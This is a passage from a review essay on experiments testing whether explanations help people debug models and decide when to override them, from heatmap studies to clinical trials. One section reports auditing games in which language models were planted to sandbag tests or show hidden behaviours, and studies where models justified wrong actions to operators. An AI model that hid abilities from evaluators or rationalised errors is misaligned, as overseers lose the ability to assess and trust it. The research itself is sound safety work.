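Feature attributions for images are usually heatmaps, also called saliency maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises animals. The participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the breed the model had named and a heatmap. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

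Participants judged four models that classified breeds. One was sound, one had learned from wrong labels, one had random numbers in part of its network, and one had to classify breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected all three faulty models, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the heatmap as their reason.

A fifth model relied on the background instead of the dog. Heatmaps should reveal this kind of fault, and they did highlight the background in a separate test on a bird-or-dog classifier. Most participants noticed that the model was relying on an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended it. The median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for this one with two of the three heatmap methods, but it was 3 for both models with the third, Integrated Gradients.

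Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. This seems slightly harsh for the first two methods, where the drop in ratings from 4 to 2 is a sign that people were suspicious, though not that they could diagnose the defect. Because everyone saw a heatmap, the study also cannot show how people would have rated the models without one.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who misunderstood the directions. Participants compared two models meant to detect trains and buses, one of which worked as intended while the other had learned from mislabelled photographs to detect cars, vans and trucks. After studying 32 examples with both models' predictions, participants answered 15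 questions, most of them about which model was more likely to be right on a new image.

Im and colleagues tested two popular heatmap methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, and an idealised heatmap that they drew by simple rules. Some participants saw no heatmaps, some saw them only on the examples, and some saw them on the test images as well. On each test image, the difference between the two models' idealised heatmaps revealed the right answer.

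| Heatmap | Accuracy with heatmaps on the examples only | Accuracy with heatmaps on the test images too |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Idealised | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Without any heatmaps, participants were right 67.8% of the time. No group's score differed significantly from that under the study's corrected test, although the fall to 48.9% came close. The published margins of error, about 9 or 10 points, match a calculation that treats each person's 15 answers as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. With about six people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result for the idealised heatmaps is more informative. These showed participants the answer, yet participants still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Nobody had told them the rules behind the highlighting, and their interpretations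 varied widely.

The idealised heatmaps may have helped people describe the models, but the evidence is weak. Of the 12 participants who saw them, 5 (41.7%) mentioned how one model responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 1 of the 6 (16.7%) who saw no heatmaps. If the heatmaps made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur about three times in ten.

Stronger evidence from the same study supports the opposite conclusion. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. The simple pattern was that blurring did not change the answer if the model had detected no train or bus in the original image. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM did. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. Some participants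 with GradCAM instead offered theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour. The heatmaps appear to have drawn participants' attention to the details of single images and away from the pattern across images.

### Finding several faults with several tools

Heatmaps were more useful as one tool among many. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty model that recognised ten species of bird. They had created the faults through their choice of training photographs. For example, every gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. Most photographs of the yellow female pine grosbeaks were missing, so the model learned to identify that species by the colour red.

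Participants could see which species the model confused, open the photographs for each confusion and look at heatmaps. They could also read a list of the features the model used most across the dataset, such as "cactus" or "water", and search for photographs containing a given feature. A reference page listed the features a bird expert would use.

Two thirds of the participants identified bugs, and the average was 3.5, with a maximum of 7. Balayn and colleagues gave full credit only when a participant also proposed a suitable correction. Many proposals were specific. For example, some participants noticed that the model mistook yellow female grosbeaks for goldfinches and suggested treating males and females as separate classes.

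Participants used different tools to form a theory and to check it. Some formed a theory from a few heatmaps, then checked it against the overall list of features. Others saw "water" on the list, wondered why a bird classifier would need it, and opened the photographs. In earlier interviews for the same project, practitioners who had few or no explanations mostly did not check their theories.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many faults the same people would have found with only the photographs and the table of confusions. Participants rarely thought to look for cases where the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason, unless the interviewer prompted them. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found support for this in other species and stopped looking. People with little experience of image models often did not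 know where to start, while three experienced participants found fewer than two faults because their idea of debugging did not match the tool. Even a careful expert may see no reason to study a model's features if they expect to find faults in other ways.

### Correcting a model through its explanation

The clearest success came from a much simpler model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder $c$ by multiplying a few probabilities:

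$$\text{score}(c) = \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

Here $\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the training messages, $f_n$ is how often word $n$ occurs in the new message, and $\Pr(w_n \mid c)$ is how common the word is in that folder:

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and $p_{nc}$ is a small extra count, normally 1, that keeps the probability above zero. Suppose the classifier's vocabulary has 10 words, which together occur 40 times in each folder. "Ice" occurs twice in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 2)/(10 + 40) = 6% for hockey and 1/50 = 2% for baseball, so each "ice" in a message triples the odds of hockey over baseball.

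EluciDebug shows these probabilities as pairs of bars, and the user can drag a bar up or down to change $p_{nc}$. If a user raises $p_{nc}$ to 7 for "ice" in the hockey folder, the probability becomes (7 + 2)/(16 + 40) = 16%, and each "ice" now favours hockey eight to one. Users can also add and remove words.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them half an hour to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program started with ten labelled messages. Thirty-seven of the participants could correct it only by labelling more messages, while the other 40 could also see and change its explanations.

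| Average result | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Classifier's F1 score, with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Classifier's F1 score, with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The people with explanations built better classifiers than the labels-only group when the classifiers used the program's short list of words, and each of their corrections improved the F1 score about twice as much. But when the researchers later rebuilt the classifiers using every word, the labels-only group had the better ones, because its members had labelled almost four times as many messages. Explanations are therefore most useful when labels are scarce. A hospital with thousands of recorded outcomes might improve its alarm more by retraining on them than by asking nurses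 to adjust weights.

To test their understanding, participants were asked why a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages as swimming or tennis. Most of the explanation group's advantage came from words with no obvious link to either sport, where it scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8. The comparison somewhat favors the explanation group, which had a list of important words beside the test, though a real user would have that list too. People with higher test scores also tended to have built better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

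EluciDebug worked largely because its explanation was the model's actual rule, not an approximation. The bars showed the numbers that the classifier multiplied, and moving a bar changed those numbers directly. Arrows then showed which predictions had become more or less confident, and an undo button let people reverse mistakes easily. The experiment introduced all these features at once, so it does not show how much the explanations would have achieved without the controls.

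People still missed one part of the rule, the effect of folder size. EluciDebug also displayed a chart of folder sizes, because a larger folder attracts more messages through $\Pr(c)$. On questions about this effect, the explanation group averaged 1.8 out of 8, and most people in both groups got none right.

### Searching for a planted flaw in a language model

Nobody can display a language model's rule as ten pairs of bars. Researchers test whether people can still diagnose one by running *auditing games*, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a blinded auditing game in 2025, but it did not include harmless models designed to raise false alarms.

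In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five language models to a team of three or four searchers. Two of the models concealed some of their abilities during tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might look suspicious.

The team spent 160 person-hours questioning the five models and applying probes to their activations. It classified one correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two flawed ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

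The probes correctly signalled deception in one flawed model, but they also raised false alarms about harmless ones, and the team struggled to decide which signals to trust. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate a success rate. Their game was harder than most real diagnosis in one respect, because the people who planted the flaws were trying to keep the team from finding them. In the invented hospital, the alarm's errors on dialysis patients are accidental, and nobody is trying to hide them.

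*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human team with an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, to test many more models. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, in each of 56 language models. The agent could submit ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied prompts and collected the model's responses. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped a little on the easiest models to audit, but helped little or not at all on the rest.

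Some tools that performed well when tested alone did not help the agent. It used them too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. The people who saw idealised heatmaps in 2023 had a similar problem.

A tool that finds planted flaws may also fail on natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 was asked about the range of random numbers a piece of code would produce, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min", but it could produce numbers larger than "max". When the researchers' AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

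Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI agents to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, even though tools of the same kinds had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

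These predictors were agents rather than people, who might make better use of the same output. But anyone with access to the model has the simpler option of making the edit and rerunning it. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars.

### Asking a language model for the diagnosis

If experiments are that easy to run, a language model could run them and report what it finds. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this on models that predict death or disability after a stroke, trained on records from a clinical trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age, or predicted an implausible jump in risk at some value of a measurement.

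GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could invent patients, submit them and read the predictions, but it could not inspect the models' internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for.

The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something real but too small to count, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something not in the model at all. A hospital would need a person or another program to test each report before acting on it.

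A statement can also be true of a model but false of patients, so a doctor who read it as medical knowledge could be misled. The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships that it had found in the unaltered models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables.

Liu and Yang's auditor had to run calculations before it reported, but a language model that only writes an explanation may not have checked anything. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied a program that adjusts electricity generation to follow German demand. After each adjustment, a language model wrote a one-sentence explanation for the operator.

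For each of three language models, the researchers picked 20 occasions when the program had made the wrong choice. Demand had moved in the opposite direction to the program's adjustment, and the program's own calculations had rated an opposite adjustment more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 wrong choices, and Gemini justified 19. The models quoted correct figures but presented the choices as cautious or as a way of smoothing out demand.

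All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they were told to explain why the program had acted as it did, which assumes it had a good reason. Raval and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the action was justified, but they have not tested that wording. They also did not record how they chose the 20 occasions, which all came from about eight days of data. They did not show the explanations to any grid operators, so the study establishes that the explanations were wrong but does not establish that they would deceive anyone.

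### What made diagnosis possible

No experiment has varied the main conditions for success one at a time, so the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways. The chance to test a guess seems to matter most. EluciDebug's users saw the effect of every change, and GPT-6 Astra could query a stroke model without limit. Johnson and colleagues' students had only 20 photographs, and one asked to retrieve other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues recommend tools for doing this, particularly ones that look for examples contradicting the guess, because people tend to look for support for what they already believe.

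Testing works best on simple models. The stroke models had 25 inputs and EluciDebug began with ten words, so methodical testing could cover most of their behavior. A language model accepts any text, so Taylor and colleagues' team could spend 160 hours testing one without trying the inputs that would have exposed a flaw. People can still misunderstand a simple model, as the folder sizes showed, but their mistaken ideas are easier to disprove.

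Knowing the subject helps people notice that something is wrong. The testers in 2020 could reject a model that called a poodle a beagle, and anybody can see that a cactus is not part of a woodpecker. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might use heatmaps more on a task they know less about. A nurse responding to an alarm is often in that position, because nobody yet knows whether the patient will deteriorate. Knowing the subject can also mislead people into assuming that a model reasons as they do. Without explanations, EluciDebug's users scored 6.7 out of 8 on words obviously linked to a sport, but only 2.8 on the others, which also influenced the classifier.

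In a hospital, these advantages usually belong to different people. The nurse knows why creatinine runs high in dialysis patients, and the developer can run the alarm on thousands of records. A tool could combine the two by letting the nurse type "on dialysis" and see that the alarm was right for 260 of 400 such patients. None of these experiments gave specialists such a tool for a model from their own field.

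## Experiments on whether experts override the model in the right places

A nurse who answers an alarm has to decide about one patient, even if nobody has worked out where the model fails. The nurse can go wrong by following a wrong output or by overruling a correct one. Anything that only makes people trust the model more will prevent some mistakes of the second kind and cause some of the first, so researchers have to count both.

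Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, did this by asking people for a diagnosis, showing them an AI system's advice, and then asking again. They calculated two rates:

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

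Suppose a nurse's first judgement is right and the alarm is wrong for 50 patients, and the nurse sticks to that judgement for 30 of them. The nurse's self-reliance is 60%. For 80 other patients, the nurse is wrong at first and the alarm is right. The nurse switches for 60 of them, so AI reliance is 75%. A nurse who always followed the alarm would score 0% on self-reliance and 100% on AI reliance.

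The 46 lay participants had to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases, and it disrupted participants' sense of when to rely on its advice. With a version trained on balanced data, their reliance improved over time. A model that fails in a consistent direction can therefore be hard to use well, even for people who see its advice repeatedly.

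Researchers have tried three remedies, which require different knowledge from whoever builds the system:

| Remedy | What the nurse in the invented hospital sees | What somebody must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a case | "Creatinine raised this patient's score by 0.31" | How the model arrived at this score |
| Describing a region | "This alarm is right for 65% of dialysis patients" | Where the model fails, and how often |
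| Withholding an output | "No prediction for this patient" | Which outputs are likely to be wrong |

### Explaining a case to clinicians

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. They then judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways.

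Each clinician judged two cases without a model, then six with one. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

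About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap over the chest X-ray. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, realise that the model was in effect responding to the patient's age, and conclude that its pneumonia score was worthless for this patient. Jabbour said afterwards that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

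Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by 11.3 points, and heatmap explanations recovered about 2.3 of those points. That gain could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians with heatmaps would still have done about 4 points worse than with no model.

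A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might never notice this harm. Suppose a model behaves like the biased one for 4% of patients, the share on dialysis in the invented hospital, and like the standard one for everyone else. With explanations, the average change would be

$$0.96 \times 4.4 - 0.04 \times 9.1 \approx +3.9 \text{ points}$$

The average would turn negative only if the biased group made up about a third of all patients. With a smaller biased group, the model would look like a success even though it made doctors worse at diagnosing the patients on whom it fails.

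Other studies with specialists have found similarly small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also went through the three conditions one after another, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

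### Fraud analysts and paper matching

Clinicians reading written cases know that no patient is waiting for their decision. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment closer to ordinary work, on which their group collaborated with Feedzai, a fraud detection company. Fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that the company already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Some saw only the model's score, and others also saw a feature attribution from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions.

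The analysts had to fit the experiment around their normal duties, which made it slow and awkward to run. So for the researchers' next project, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers, they used stand-ins for the real users and a simplified task designed with an expert on peer review. Some participants saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods. Most of them believed the highlights were helpful, but as a group they made significantly worse decisions than participants who saw no highlights.

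Explanations failed to improve decisions in both projects. The projects differed in subject as well as in who took part, so comparing them can't show how much it matters to test real users. The paper-matching result is also a reason to be cautious about interviews in which forecasters and other experts said that explanations increased their trust, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it misleads them.

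Chen and Talwalkar's group did improve paper matching by highlighting sentences in the submitted paper that resembled sentences in a reviewer's own work. Participants who saw these highlights did better than those who saw model explanations and those who saw no highlights. The highlights pointed to evidence that a person could check and revealed nothing about the model.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* that explanations often do not let people verify an answer, or make verifying it too much work, which could explain this result. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations and instead have qualified experts verify AI systems' outputs. Expert verification is more practical for matching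 papers than for predicting deterioration, because nobody can check that prediction when it is made.

The group also tried to predict which explanations would be useful before taking up analysts' time. It simulated a user by training a simple model to tell fraudulent purchases from honest ones, using only what an analyst would see on the screen. If adding the explanation does not improve the model's performance, the explanation probably contains little extra information. This is close to the value-of-information test that Hullman recommends. At Feedzai, tests with simulated users gave the same negative result as tests with real ones. But the model uses everything on the screen and is under no time pressure, so this method is better at ruling out useless explanations than at showing that a good one would help a person.

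### What the meta-analyses add

A single experiment with a few dozen people can easily miss a small benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed categories. It reports effects in standard deviations so that they can be compared across tasks.

| Comparison | Average effect |
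|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means about 54% of people with explanations would beat the typical person who had only the AI's output, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. In the most careful studies, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. Feature attributions did slightly better than explanations based on similar examples or on what would have changed the answer, but the differences were not significant.

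Most of the gain over working alone therefore comes from the AI's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effects and found that people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average did worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. The combination beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone. This makes sense if people who are good at the task are also good at spotting a wrong answer.

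Most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind that analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, gave no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 studies had any condition that revealed them.

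When people saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people saw both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty interval includes zero. Without explanations, learning the right answers made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

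This theory is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied the feedback, and the figure for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 effects. Haag's average can't show whether the theory is right either, because it leaves out studies that gave explanations only after the task, as a lesson for the next one. The theory would also be hard to apply to frozen accounts and prevented deteriorations, where people often never learn the right answer.

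All of these results also depend on who decides which answers are right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in the public database. But the AI had learned from labels in the same database, so a student who copied one of its mistakes would be marked correct if the database contained the same mistake.

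A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The new grades are open to dispute because the three readers often disagreed at first, and 27 images are too few for a strong test. Even so, much of the apparent benefit had come from X-rays that the readers found too ambiguous.

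### Telling people in advance where the model fails

An operator can learn whether the model is failing directly from a description of a failure region, but has to work it out from an explanation of a single case. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, describes users as having a mental rule that sorts inputs into those they can trust the AI with and those they can't. A user with a perfect rule would know exactly when to override the model. The boundary between the two sets of inputs is the model's *error boundary*.

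Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. According to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), Bansal and colleagues' main finding was that people worked best with systems whose errors were simple to define and predictable. "Patients on dialysis" is simple but not predictable, because the invented alarm is still right about most of those patients. A boundary can also move if the developer retrains the alarm, and what the nurse has learned about it may then no longer be true.

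People who understand a failure can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the researchers had sabotaged the AI players. One AI player would stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could prevent the failure by using their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. The game let them change the situation, but a nurse cannot take a patient off dialysis just to make an alarm work properly.

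Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of an AI's weaknesses on 225 people recruited online. They spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, others had the help of an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and a third group had the AI and a short description of its weaknesses. Each person judged 30 items, including 10 from two categories on which the AI did much worse than usual. For those 10, the third group saw the AI's accuracy on that category.

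The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people correct more of the AI's mistakes on items with descriptions and by leading them to rely on the AI more for the rest. Neither effect appeared everywhere. A description added little when the mistake was already obvious, or when people knew the AI was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer themselves. The descriptions also did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

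Relying more on the AI elsewhere helps only if the AI is better there. Most of the invented alarm's errors fall outside the dialysis group, and a nurse who has learned to distrust it for dialysis patients might check other patients less carefully. The experiment also favoured descriptions, because a third of the items came from weak groups, compared with 4% of patients in the hospital, and the software identified those items for the participant.

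Mozannar and colleagues instead taught people about the AI before they started work. Their earlier study had asked participants to describe the AI's weak regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they made better decisions than the rest. In the new version, an algorithm finds the regions, a language model describes each one in words, and people learn in a training session whether to rely on the AI there.

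The algorithm doesn't simply look for regions where the AI is weak. It looks for regions $N$ in which people's present habits lead to mistakes that a rule would prevent:

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \big[\,\ell(y_i, \text{habit}_i) - \ell(y_i, \text{rule}_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the right decision in case $i$, and $\ell$ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose the nurses follow the alarm for 300 of the 400 dialysis patients and use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time, for the other 100. They get about 195 + 80 = 275 right. If they learned to use their own judgement for all 400, they would get 320 right, a gain of 45. But if they already ignore the alarm for dialysis patients, teaching them to do so gains nothing, even though the performance gap is still 27 points, so the regions where the model is weakest are not always the ones worth teaching.

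The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people spotted traffic lights in noisy road images. On multiple-choice questions, it had no effect, and showing people the recommendations during the task without training made them do worse. Whether this kind of advice helps or hurts evidently depends on the task, so a hospital would have to test its own version.

Neither study tested people in their own profession. Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a dynamic control task. A natural follow-up to the 2023 study would tell clinicians in plain words that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80, so that they wouldn't have to infer this from a highlighted patch on a bone.

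### A chart of the model's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's overall bias, which showed how biased it was and against which ethnic group. The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the figures in the charts at random.

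Daish and colleagues report that the charts made people's decisions fairer. Their main measure was the difference between a participant's accuracy on two groups, such as Black and white candidates, regardless of which group came out ahead. This difference shrank across the three conditions, but participants also made more decisions in each successive condition, and the difference shrinks with more decisions even if nobody is biased. An unbiased person who judges four candidates from each group may well get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points.

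The last column below shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if people judged 60% of the candidates correctly, on average, in both groups.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex | Gap expected with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

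None of the reported gaps is larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions across conditions, but the figures above suggest that those unequal numbers could account for the whole decline. Giving people the same number of decisions in every condition would have avoided the problem.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Decisions to deny parole were right 63% of the time with the charts, against 45% for people alone. The 45% is puzzling because half of all the candidates had reoffended, so denying parole at random would be right half the time. It may reflect people who denied parole only once or twice. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 76 to 65 out of 100. The experiment is weak evidence that explanations improve fairness. It also couldn't show whether people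 had learned when to follow good advice, because the AI's advice was no better than chance.

### Withholding the output

If people can't tell which outputs are wrong, a system could hide those outputs and let people decide on their own. Researchers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people will then decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states, again with cases of acute respiratory failure.

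Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and each disease had its own standard treatment. For three of the six patients, at least one score was badly wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the badly wrong scores. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

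These are the results for the decisions on which the AI was unreliable:

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The wrong score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message in place of the score | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores recovered 5 of the 12 points of lost accuracy and brought unnecessary treatments down almost to their level without AI. But missed treatments remained as common as when clinicians saw the wrong score, and significantly more common than with no AI. For respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be the worse error, since a patient who goes without antibiotics for pneumonia may be harmed more than one who receives them unnecessarily.

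Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other diseases. If the AI rated heart failure as likely and gave no score for pneumonia, a clinician might treat the heart failure and stop there. This could not happen with an alarm that has only one output. In an earlier study of a conservation task, people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

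Experience with such tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with the message. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

Even the partial recovery required information that no working system has. The researchers chose which scores to hide using the patients' true diagnoses, which several physicians had established by reviewing the records. They hid every wrong score and a few right ones for realism, about 11% of the total. By contrast, if a hospital hid the alarm for all dialysis patients, 65% of the hidden outputs would be right.

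A rough calculation suggests that hiding all the model's outputs for dialysis patients could do more harm than good. Of every 100 outputs hidden, 35 are wrong. If hiding a wrong output raises the chance of a right decision by 5 points, as in the experiment, clinicians gain 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 right decisions. They also lose any help from the 65 right outputs. That loss exceeds the gain if seeing a right output improves a decision by more than 1.75 / 65, or about 2.7 points. In the 2023 study, a standard model that was sometimes wrong improved diagnoses by 2.9 points.

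The earlier estimate of 60 more right decisions from routing dialysis patients to clinicians came from comparing clinicians' decisions with the alarm's. On a ward where clinicians already make the final decision, the relevant comparison is between clinicians who see the alarm and clinicians who don't, and the gain from withholding it could be much smaller or even negative. Describing the region to clinicians instead of withholding the output would leave both right and wrong outputs on the screen. None of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same patients, so a hospital choosing between them would have to do so itself.

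## Experiments on repairing a model once a fault is found

A hospital that knows where its alarm fails can ask the developer to change the alarm itself. To judge the new version, the hospital needs to know how many wrong outputs the change corrects, how many correct ones it makes wrong, and whether a simpler fix, such as a new line in a prompt or more training, would have worked as well. Few experiments measure all three, and for some repairs, a hospital relying on its own records would reach the wrong conclusion.

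### Editing a curve by hand

The pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma is a generalized additive model with 46 features. It adds the values of its curves to get a patient's log-odds of death, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the patient's risk of dying. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma is lower. This is probably because doctors treated these patients sooner and more intensively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to admit might turn away patients with asthma who would die without hospital care.

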